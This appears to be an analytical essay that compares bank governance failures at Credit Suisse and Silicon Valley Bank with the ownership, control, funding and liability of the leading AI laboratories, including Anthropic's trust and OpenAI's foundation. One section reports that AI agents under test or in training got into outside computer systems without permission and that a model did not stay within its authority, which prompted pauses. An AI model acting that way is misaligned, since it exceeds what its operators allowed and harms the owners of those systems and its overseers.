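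Clients withdrew 138 billion Swiss francs from Credit Suisse in the last three months of 2022, after rumours about the bank spread on social media. On 15 March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States, its largest shareholder, the Saudi National Bank, ruled out investing more. Credit Suisse's share price fell by 30 per cent, and depositors took out 13.2 billion francs that day. The Swiss central bank provided more than 50 billion francs in emergency loans, and on 19 March the authorities announced that UBS would take over Credit Suisse.

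The takeover reversed the usual order of losses. Holders of additional tier 1 bonds, which lose value or convert to shares when a bank gets into serious trouble, lost all of their $17 billion. Shareholders, who normally lose everything first, received a small payment from UBS.

In its 2023 report on the collapse, which Becht and colleagues cite, FINMA calculated that over ten financial years the bank paid more than 33 billion francs in variable pay while making a total net loss of 2.1 billion. The regulator concluded that these payments depended mainly on what competitors paid and only secondarily on the bank's own results. That suggests a different problem from the one in risk-shifting theory, because pay that hardly depends on results gives executives little reason either to gamble for shareholders or to avoid losses.

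The Archegos loss is also a poor example of risk-shifting. In the example with two plans, owners gamble because the insurer covers part of the loss if the gamble fails. Credit Suisse absorbed the whole $5 billion and kept operating, so its shareholders bore the loss. They would have preferred the bank to demand more collateral from Archegos, and risk officers had raised concerns.

Becht and colleagues describe the board as gambling to save the bank, which the theory predicts when owners have little left to lose. They also say that Credit Suisse had adequate capital to the end, and that clients left because they lost confidence in its management. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because owners of a well-capitalised bank still have a lot to lose. But investors valued Credit Suisse well below the equity in its accounts, which suggests they expected little from its future business. Such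 low franchise value can make a gamble attractive even when capital looks sufficient.

The shareholders also opposed the board at times. Votes against the pay report reached 45 per cent in 2021 and 49 per cent in 2023. In 2021, the head of the board's risk committee also resigned hours before the meeting, after several large investors said they would vote against him. Becht and colleagues argue that shareholders were angry because the risks had failed, and wanted the same strategy carried out better. Some may have felt that way, but investors who wanted less risk would also remove the director responsible for overseeing it.

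UBS, also a listed Swiss company, had to hold the same binding votes, yet it was strong enough to buy Credit Suisse in 2023. The voting rule alone therefore cannot explain why Credit Suisse failed. The two banks had different strategies and managers, and needing a state rescue in 2008 may have made UBS's board more careful.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. Its main problem was a familiar one in banking. It had used deposits that customers could withdraw at any time to buy long-term bonds that paid low fixed rates. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent a year loses about a quarter of its value if market rates rise to 4.5 per cent. If a bank had 8 in equity for every 100 in assets and held a third of its assets in such bonds, that loss would wipe out its equity.

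Under accounting rules, a bank that intends to keep a bond until it matures does not have to deduct such a fall in value from its capital. It does have to take the loss if it must sell the bond to repay depositors. The Federal Reserve's inspector general, whose report Becht and colleagues quote, found that Silicon Valley Bank had ignored early signs of the danger, removed its hedges against rising rates and built up large unrealised losses.

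Removing the hedges could have been risk-shifting. Protection against rising rates costs money, and a bank without it earns more if rates fall or stay low. If rates rise far enough, depositors or the insurer bear part of the loss. A bad forecast could also explain the decision. The Federal Reserve blamed the bank's leaders for failing to manage basic interest-rate and liquidity risks, and its board for failing to hold them to account.

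The bank's oversight of risk was weak. It had no official chief risk officer for eight months of 2022, while rates were rising quickly, and none of the seven directors on its risk committee had held a senior job in risk management. These facts fit Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that banks with stronger risk officers did better in the earlier crisis. They are weaker evidence about whether shareholders wanted the risk.

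Becht and colleagues add that 89 per cent of shareholder votes supported the executives' pay in 2022. The figure was 94 per cent at Signature Bank, another American bank that failed that month. These votes show that investors did not object, but shareholders might approve a pay plan because they like the risk it encourages, because they have not noticed the risk, or because the bank has recently done well. The votes would be evidence of risk-shifting only if support were higher at banks with more dangerous pay plans.

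Most of the money deposited at Silicon Valley Bank was above the insurance limit, so its largest depositors had reason to watch the bank. They reacted suddenly and very late, and the government then protected all of them. A bank's owners may expect such a rescue even when its depositors are formally uninsured, and this one will have strengthened that expectation.

### Proposals to give creditors more influence

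If the main conflict is between shareholders and creditors, pay tied to the share price cannot resolve it. Becht and colleagues recommend paying executives partly in contingent convertible bonds, which lose value or turn into shares when the bank's capital falls too low. In 2012, a European group led by Erkki Liikanen, governor of Finland's central bank, had already recommended paying part of bonuses in bonds that absorb losses, but later EU legislation did not require it.

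Credit Suisse had already tried something similar. Its executives could receive part of their deferred pay as Contingent Capital Awards, which were modelled on such bonds, although the 2022 pay plan capped cash and these awards at a combined 2 million francs per executive. The awards may have been too small compared with the executives' shares, so they do not prove that the idea fails. But Becht and colleagues, who suggest that executives holding the bonds would have shared the bondholders' losses, do not discuss why the existing awards made so little difference.

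A second proposal, by Goodhart and Lastra, would impose extra personal liability on a bank's insiders if it failed. Insiders are the owners who can influence the bank's decisions, including senior executives, directors and activist investors with seats on the board. Exempting other shareholders would avoid the problem of billing millions of small investors, and the proposal comes closest to the conditions in New England, where the bankers with more to lose were more careful. But capable people with a lot of property might refuse to serve as directors, leaving the seats to people with little to lose.

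Becht and colleagues prefer to let the deposit insurer nominate or appoint some of a bank's directors. American bank failures from 2007 to 2010 cost the deposit insurance fund $79.3 billion, yet the insurer had no vote on the strategies that led to them. There is a precedent at the aerospace company Safran, where the French state owns about 11 per cent of the shares but can appoint directors and veto some major decisions because it depends on the company for national defence.

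A director from the insurer would have seen Credit Suisse's strategy before the bank adopted it. FINMA had about 40 full-time staff to supervise Switzerland's two largest banks, and said Swiss law gave it no direct influence over their strategies. But the other directors could have outvoted that director, and a supervisor may find it harder to criticise a strategy that its own appointee approved.

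An insurer's director could also be too cautious. Becht and colleagues say that the ideal probability of failure for a systemically important bank is zero, but a bank could approach that only by refusing many loans worth making. If the risky plan's good outcome in the example is 122, society is better off with that plan unless a failure would do serious harm outside the bank. A director who answered only to the insurer would still vote against it, because the insurer pays 8 in the bad outcome and gains nothing in the good one.

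## Who controls the leading AI laboratories and who bears their losses

At the most insulated banks that Ferreira and his co-authors studied, a majority of shareholders needed about two years to replace the board. At the companies behind the leading American AI laboratories, the holders of most of the ordinary shares cannot replace the board unless a founder, a foundation or a trust agrees. The table shows the position in late 2026. It includes Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, because his AI laboratory, xAI, is now part of it.

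| Company | Who chooses the directors | How long holders of most ordinary shares would need to replace the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation | No time limit applies, because investors do not elect directors |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the other three | No time limit applies while the trust keeps its special share |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, through shares with extra votes | Impossible while he has most of the votes |
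| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together have just over half of the votes | Impossible unless one of them agrees |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who has most of the votes | Impossible unless he agrees |

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are supposed to use their power for a public purpose, while Musk, Page, Brin and Zuckerberg can use theirs as they choose. Anthropic has both kinds of protection.

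### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty.

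Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the share sale, describes five classes of share. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares, mostly for business partners, have the same claim on profits but generally no vote. The other three classes carry votes but no claim on profits. Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Class F to the founders and Class E to other employees, who vote only on certain matters.

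The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and their backgrounds include AI safety, national security and public policy. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and they do not set strategy. Their appointees are a majority only when all four of the trust's board seats are filled. In early October 2026 one of those seats was vacant, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie.

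Seven Anthropic founders jointly own the single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the number of votes adjusts to keep that percentage constant. If investors held 6 billion Class A votes, the founders' share would carry about 6.02 billion. If Anthropic then issued another billion Class A shares, the founders' votes would rise to about 7.03 billion.

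Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can decide how to vote its share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If they cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the Class A shareholders' vote. The founders also own Class A shares, which give each about 1.6 per cent of the total vote. Voting together, they would have about 61 per cent.

The founders' share was a late addition. The first of Anthropic's seven drafts had no such share and left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of the drafts. In September, the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Under the charter that loops described, holders of voting preferred shares, the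 kind that venture investors usually buy, elected one of the seven directors, but none of the five classes in the new structure gives outside investors a director of their own.

New investors accepted these terms too. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had proposed a week earlier. The investors may have trusted the founders, or expected the shares to rise.

### Who can override the trust

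The rules for changing the trust matter as much as its power to elect directors, and they have never been fully public. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's outside lawyers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, said that a large enough majority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees to protect investors, and that the majority required would grow as the technology became more powerful. An essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, replied that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

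The charter in force just before the listing gave the trust more protection on paper. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But loops suspects that the private trust agreement contains another way for shareholders to dissolve the trust.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together. If he is right, outside investors cannot remove the trust to raise profits, but it is less well protected against the people whose decisions it is meant to check.

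The founders' control has no expiry date, but it can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day period then begins, after which the company takes back the share without paying for it. Class A shareholders would therefore wait about a year and a half, and would then fill only the seats that the trust does not.

The board would also become staggered at that point, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the trust's special share had also disappeared, shareholders would need two annual meetings to win four of the seven seats, much like shareholders at the most insulated banks. Facebook adopted a similar rule when it listed in 2012. Its board would become staggered only once the founder's class of shares lost its majority of the votes.

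### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of the company after the change, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, and the foundation held about 26 per cent.

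The foundation has a separate right to appoint the company's directors and replace them at any time, so its power does not depend on the size of that stake. Delaware's attorney general, who had to review the change, also secured a commitment that directors will consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide questions of safety and security. They must disregard shareholders' financial interests in those decisions, a rule that no bank in the earlier sections had.

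However, when the new structure began, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. A foundation cannot supervise a company with much independence if the same people run both.

OpenAI's history also shows that legal control can fail. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. Investors pressed for his return, and nearly all of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left. No shareholder could have voted those directors out, but the staff could defeat them by threatening to leave. Many of the staff stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares.

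OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but postponed it. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company would probably be ready in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*.

### Founders with extra votes

Alphabet and Meta gave their founders shares with ten votes each and sold the public shares with one vote or none. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta with roughly 13 per cent of the shares. Meta has since tried to preserve his control through a recapitalisation, which opponents challenged in a Delaware court in late 2026, according to The Legal 500. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces parts of Anthropic's structure to Meta's and SpaceX's.

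The resemblance is closest in the founders' share. Anthropic's founders describe themselves as stewards of its mission, but like Zuckerberg, they can vote as they like. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and have a public purpose to serve, though that does not guarantee good judgement about AI. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The directors it has chosen include the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a co-founder of Netflix.

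### What executives and staff own

Anthropic's founders have far more at stake than the bank chief executives of 2006 did. Each keeps about 240 million shares after selling some 3.4 million in the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each holding is worth about $20 billion at the offer price. A 1 per cent rise in the share price adds roughly $200 million to Amodei's wealth, compared with about $468,000 for the median chief executive in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample.

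Anthropic counts its finance chief, Krishna Rao, as holding about 9.5 million shares, but more than 98 per cent of these are options. He joined in April 2024, when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value, so most of his options probably now behave much like shares.

Trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they choose may own shares. One of those directors, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, owns only 9,410 shares. A charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering but did not commit to it.

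Anthropic's executives and staff must wait before selling most of their shares, but the wait is shorter than reformers proposed for bank executives. The founders must wait up to a year and most other holders up to 180 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Employees who are not founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. Bhagat and Bolton wanted bank executives to keep their shares until two to four years after leaving their jobs.

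OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025, at a $500 billion valuation. Altman received no shares in that month's reorganisation.

### Who supplies the money

Anthropic has raised most of its money from investors rather than lenders. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised before the listing, of which $131 billion remained. Some of the money came through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes gained value as Anthropic's shares did, and accounting rules treated that gain as a loss to the company. This accounts for most of the $104 billion net loss Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026. Little of that loss was cash, and Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted in practice.

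Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are a heavier burden. By early November it had agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that future leases alone came to $417 billion in the October filing. These commitments resemble debt because Anthropic owes the money even if its revenue is lower than expected.

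Anthropic owes about $70 billion within a year. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and in November it raised about $79 billion from the public and $26 billion from a private sale of shares. These sums add up to $237 billion, which is more than three times what it owes in the first year but only about a quarter of everything it owes. The rest has to come from future revenue or new investors. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

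Many of Anthropic's investors also do business with it. The buyers in the private sale were Microsoft, Alphabet and the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC. At the offer price, Amazon and Google each had stakes worth more than $100 billion. Google also competes with Anthropic and sells it computing. If Anthropic failed, a company like Google could lose an investment and a major customer at once.

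OpenAI depends more on money it has yet to raise. It sold $122 billion of shares in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. SmartAsset cites reports that the company expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030.

The other three companies can pay for AI partly from their other businesses. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, and the total later rose to $85.7 billion. Investors who bought its shares for the rocket and satellite businesses therefore also share in xAI's losses. Meta and Alphabet earn large profits from advertising, but they also borrow. In October 2025 Meta formed a venture for a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. Funds of the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 per cent of the venture, but Meta kept some of the risk by guaranteeing part of the site's future value.

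### The dispute over a government backstop

American AI laboratories have nothing like deposit insurance. But in November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps the government would help finance its computing. She spoke of a federal "backstop" that would make borrowing cheaper. OpenAI's plans at the time implied spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

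After an outcry, Friar said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one leading laboratory failed, others would take its place.

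These statements are not binding, and investors can expect a rescue that no official has promised, as they did with Australian banks in the early 1990s. Sacks's argument is also weaker now, because the collapse of a company with $895 billion of commitments would hurt its suppliers, some of which also supply or partly own its rivals. Economists have shown that investors charged some banks less for funding because they expected a rescue, but nobody has shown that investors currently do this for AI laboratories.

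### If a laboratory caused a disaster

If the company caused a disaster that harmed outsiders, the victims would have claims on it, as its lenders and suppliers do. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral usually get paid first, and the victims share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors.

A hypothetical laboratory has $200 billion in assets and owes $50 billion to secured lenders and $300 billion to suppliers. Courts then award $600 billion to people its system has harmed. After the secured lenders are paid, $150 billion remains for the $900 billion owed to suppliers and victims. Victims receive a proportional share of $100 billion and bear the other $500 billion themselves, while shareholders lose only their investment.

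A richer parent company doesn't necessarily change this, because a parent is a shareholder of its subsidiary and limited liability can protect it from the subsidiary's debts. Courts might also award less than the full harm, particularly if victims could not prove which company's model had caused it. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

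### Who decided to slow down in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026, after AI agents under test or in training got into outside computer systems without permission. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In late September it announced a broader pause covering the training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

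OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority, according to a Reuters summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

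The companies presented these as their own decisions. There is no clear public evidence that investors requested, opposed or took part in them, or that either board held a vote. Investors may have shared their views privately, since both companies were preparing to raise money. Anthropic's share sale suggests that its pause did not deter buyers, though they had many other reasons to buy.

Amodei has promised more restraint. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he urged the whole industry to slow down. On the day Anthropic went public, he said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

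Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as more cautious. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own, but would take the essay's other steps only along with the rest of the industry. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would delay a model it thought unsafe but would not slow down generally unless its rivals did too. The prospectus also warns investors that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Shareholders who dislike such a delay could sell their shares but could not vote to reverse it.

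### What the White House accord asks of boards

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on the most advanced AI. The accord calls for the companies to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

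The committee will change little for some signatories. Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI has had a safety committee since 2024, which can stop the release of a model under the terms of the company's 2025 reorganisation.

An external auditor could add more by reporting problems that managers had missed or played down. But the directors who received the report would still depend on whoever controls the company to keep their seats. If a committee at Meta wanted to stop a model that Zuckerberg wanted to release, he would have enough votes to replace its members at the next annual meeting.

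## Whether the bank findings apply to AI laboratories

People who expect investors to restrain AI laboratories can point to how much large shareholders such as Amazon and Google would lose in a disaster. Investors also want a company to last because most of its value lies in future profits, and at an ordinary company they can replace managers who endanger those profits. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the most advanced AI, lists the largest asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds among those who should question the laboratories.

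In *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda on AI*, Friedman argues that where governments cannot agree, only large, diversified asset owners have the reach to impose limits on AI. He proposes a "capital compact", in which a neutral non-profit would standardise what companies disclose and compare the companies. He presents this as risk management that would not require investors to give up returns.

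Bank shareholders in 2006 also had a lot to lose, and several studies found that they lost more at banks where they had more influence. Whether AI laboratories would follow the same pattern depends on what caused it. If the cause was heavy borrowing and deposit insurance, laboratories funded mainly by shareholders might behave differently.

### A laboratory with no debt

A hypothetical laboratory has no debt and has just finished a new model. If it delays the release to do more safety work, it is worth 100. If it releases the model now, it has a 97 per cent chance of being worth 110 and a 3 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves it worthless and costs outsiders 2,000.

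| | Delay | Release, no disaster | Release, disaster | Release, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 100 | 110 | 0 | 106.7 |
| Outsiders | 0 | 0 | −2,000 | −60 |
| Total | 100 | 110 | −2,000 | 46.7 |

Owners prefer to release now, although this produces less than half the total that a delay would. No lender or deposit insurer pays for the risk they take, and in the bad outcome they lose everything they invested. The conflict comes entirely from harm to others, so it doesn't depend on debt.

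The hope that investors will restrain a laboratory is partly right, because these owners would prefer to delay a release if the chance of disaster were above about 9 per cent. But if outsiders' losses count too, delay is better whenever the chance is above about 0.5 per cent. Between those two figures, even owners who carefully protect their own interests will want a release that does more harm than good.

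The result also depends on the size of the outside loss. If outsiders lost 200 in a disaster instead of 2,000, the average total from releasing would be 100.7, and the owners' choice would be right. The bank comparison therefore matters most to people who think AI could do harm many times greater than a laboratory's value.

### When the damages exceed the company's assets

The usual remedy when a company harms outsiders is to make it pay, but a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a person or company "judgment-proof" if they can't pay a court award in full. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 exactly like one with a liability of $30,000. In one of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars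 in losses, because the company can lose no more than its $100 million.

In the laboratory example, the disaster already leaves the company worth nothing, so making it liable for the full 2,000 changes nothing. Liability would make some difference if the company could otherwise have carried on as before. The owners would then be certain of 110 from releasing now if the company weren't liable, but would again expect 106.7 if it were. Liability would therefore cut their gain from choosing speed by a third, and raising the damages couldn't cut it any further.

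Shavell distinguished doing something too dangerous from taking too little care while doing it. Suppose the laboratory could spend 3 on a precaution that cuts the chance of disaster from 3 to 1 per cent. The average harm to outsiders would fall by 40, but the owners wouldn't buy the precaution because their expected payoff, net of its cost, would fall from 106.7 to 105.9.

The legal standard can change this. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless. If the disaster would leave the company intact apart from the damages, a negligence rule lets the owners spend 3 on the precaution and be certain of keeping 107. They take the precaution because 107 is slightly more than the 106.7 they would expect without it. Shavell's model shows in general that being judgment-proof weakens care less under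 negligence than under strict liability.

The negligence rule has weaknesses too. The owners would still release the model, because they would no longer have to pay for the remaining 1 per cent chance of disaster. A court would also have to know which precautions a careful laboratory takes, and the technology is changing too fast for that to be settled. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil's summary of his own research, lists two main gaps in current law. Plaintiffs have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish and deter.

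Evidence from other industries suggests that companies respond to limits on what they can lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the most advanced AI, reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong signs of this response, known as the judgment-proof effect. Those studies concern hazards such as oil drilling, where accidents happen often enough for researchers to count them. Nobody can yet measure the effect for AI disasters.

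Some AI disasters might leave the developer owing no damages. Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, mainly covers direct physical injury and damage. In *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, Armour and Gordon (2014) point out that people generally can't recover purely financial losses. They use this to explain why tort law did nothing to restrain banks, and they mention faulty software as a possible case outside finance. If an AI system shut down a payment network for a week, thousands of businesses might lose sales without a claim against its developer.

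### Where laboratories differ from banks

American AI laboratories have no deposit insurance, so their investors and suppliers have good reason to ask how likely they are to fail. That scrutiny covers only what the investors and suppliers could lose. People who might suffer from a model's release usually have no contract with the laboratory, so they can't charge it more for taking risks. Insured depositors don't charge banks more for taking risks either, but an insurer has promised to repay them, and no insurer has promised to repay people harmed by a model.

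Some of the bank evidence supports the view that the missing safety net matters. Laeven and Levine found no extra risk at banks with large owners in countries without deposit insurance. But their z-scores measured the danger to the bank itself, which the owners of an uninsured bank have reason to limit. A company can still greatly harm outsiders even when its owners and lenders have priced their own risks correctly. And in nineteenth-century New England, bankers with less personal liability took more risk even though there was no deposit insurance.

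Governments may also respond differently. A bank harms the public by failing, so governments try to prevent the failure. Armour and Gordon contrast this with BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. After the spill, the American government let BP know that it might lose its licences to drill in the United States, and BP set up a fund to compensate the victims. By the end of 2013, BP had recorded charges of $42.7 billion. Because of the threat, BP's shareholders stood to lose the value of its whole American business, whereas a bank rescue reduces what shareholders can lose.

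A government could threaten an AI laboratory in the same way, for example by banning its models. The threat would deter owners who might otherwise expect to keep a thriving company after a disaster. But the owners in the example already stand to lose everything and still choose to release the model. BP was also rich enough to pay. And a government that relied on a laboratory for defence, or feared falling behind another country, might protect the laboratory instead.

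Franchise value is the difference that most favours the laboratories, because a valuable company with little to gain from speed has reason to be careful. Anthropic's market value of about $2 trillion comes mainly from profits that investors expect in future, which a disaster could end. Suppose a laboratory is worth 1,000 and releasing early still adds only 10. Its owners would then prefer to delay if the chance of disaster were above about 1 per cent, instead of 9 per cent.

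But competition can make delay expensive. If a rival would win most of the laboratory's customers in the meantime, the company might be worth only 60 after a delay. Its owners would then prefer to release now even if the chance of disaster were 45 per cent, much like the owners of a failing bank, who gamble because they would lose the business anyway if they were cautious. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, argues that this pressure also erodes laboratories' voluntary safety commitments, because when one laboratory weakens its standards, its rivals can gain by doing the same.

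Long-term investors have this problem too. An investor who plans to hold the shares for twenty years cares even more than a short-term investor about which company will lead the industry by then. Such an investor wants the company to last, and so wants it both to avoid disaster and to keep up with its competitors.

### Founders and investors

In the bank theory, shareholder power increases risk because managers are more cautious than shareholders. At an AI laboratory, the managers may be less cautious than the shareholders. Suppose the founder who controls the hypothetical laboratory thinks the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, while its investors think it is 10 per cent. The founder expects 108.9 from releasing now and the investors expect 99, so the investors would prefer to delay. Giving them more power would then make the laboratory safer.

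Founders might be more optimistic than their investors because they chose to build the technology and have spent years defending it. They may also want to be first for reasons that have little to do with money. But a founder with most of a fortune in one company has a financial reason to be cautious, and some founders started their laboratories because they worried about the dangers. The bank studies do little to settle whether founders would take more risk, since they found more risk at some banks with large owners and less at others.

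A vote at Meta suggests that other investors there want more oversight than Mark Zuckerberg does. At the annual meeting in May 2026, the most popular proposal on AI governance won about 27 per cent of the votes and failed, according to UAO Research (2026), which writes for large diversified investors. If Zuckerberg still had about 61 per cent of the votes and opposed the proposal, roughly 70 per cent of the other votes were in favour. But voting for better governance costs an investor almost nothing, so the result doesn't show that these investors would accept lower profits for more safety.

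At OpenAI and Anthropic, investors may want less restraint than the people in control. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object that both companies raise billions of dollars from investors who want profits but let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up for humanity's benefit. They think this conflict may be impossible to manage. If investors won, the companies would probably give up less profit, including for safety.

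An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the opposite arrangement, an ordinary for-profit company, is badly suited to restraining itself when safety conflicts with profit, because such companies are generally expected under American corporate law to maximise shareholders' wealth. More shareholder power could therefore make Meta safer and Anthropic less safe, or the reverse, depending on what each company's founders and investors want.

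### Investors who own the rest of the market

So far, the owners in the example have cared only about the laboratory's value. Most large investors also own shares in thousands of other companies, which a disaster would damage. In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2021) argues that such investors, often called universal owners, should want to stop one company from harming the others if their share of the benefit is larger than their share of the cost.

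Condon developed the argument to explain why large investors were pressing oil companies to cut emissions. In her example, the fund manager BlackRock forces Chevron and Exxon to reduce their emissions by 40 per cent, and their share prices fall by 20 per cent. BlackRock loses $6.3 billion on the two companies, but she estimates that it avoids $9.7 billion of climate damage to the rest of its portfolio over a century. She calls the calculation an oversimplification.

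An investor who owns 5 per cent of the hypothetical laboratory expects to gain 0.335 (5 per cent of 6.7) from releasing the model now, while outsiders expect to lose 60. The investor will therefore prefer to delay if their other investments bear more than about 0.56 per cent of the outside loss. That is a low threshold for a large fund, so the diversified-owner argument is a serious reply to the bank comparison.

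A fund that owns 5 per cent of every listed company bears 5 per cent of whatever those companies lose, so it prefers to delay only if listed companies bear more than about 11 per cent of the total outside loss. This threshold doesn't depend on the fund's size, so it is the same for a fund that owns 1 per cent of each company.

Whether a disaster would pass that threshold depends on who suffers from it. A long failure of the banking system or the electricity grid would probably pass it easily, but a disaster that mainly killed people, or ruined small businesses and households, might not. Tallarita makes this objection to Condon's argument about the climate in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023). Index funds, which hold the whole market instead of choosing shares, bear the losses of large companies but not those of consumers or very small firms. A fund could even favour policies that protect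 large companies by harming other people.

Tallarita also found that the funds' investments are spread unevenly across the world. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 per cent of the world's people and 15 per cent of its output. They account for only 8 per cent of the revenues of the companies held by BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds, weighted by the funds' holdings. An AI disaster that fell mainly on poorer countries would hardly affect these funds.

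His point about time applies less to AI. Investors usually discount future losses at 7 per cent a year or more, while most experts would discount climate damage at 1 to 3 per cent. At 7 per cent, a loss of $100 in fifty years counts as about $3 today, compared with $37 at 2 per cent. If a dangerous model could cause a disaster within a few years of its release, the choice of rate would matter much less.

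#### Why they did not restrain the banks

Institutional investors held shares across the wider market in 2007 too, and the financial crisis damaged nearly all of it. According to the diversified-owner argument, they should have pressed banks to be more careful. Yet Erkens and his co-authors found that financial firms with more institutional ownership took more risk before the crisis and had lower returns during it.

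Armour and Gordon accept that diversified shareholders should have wanted less risk, and explain why this preference had so little effect. In their example, a manager and a group of diversified investors each own half of a bank worth $1 million. The investors also have $100 million in other companies. A risky strategy has a 90 per cent chance of earning $333,000 and a 10 per cent chance of destroying the bank. The bank's failure would reduce the value of all other companies by 10 per cent. On average, the manager gains $100,000, while the investors gain the same on the bank but lose $1 million on their other holdings.

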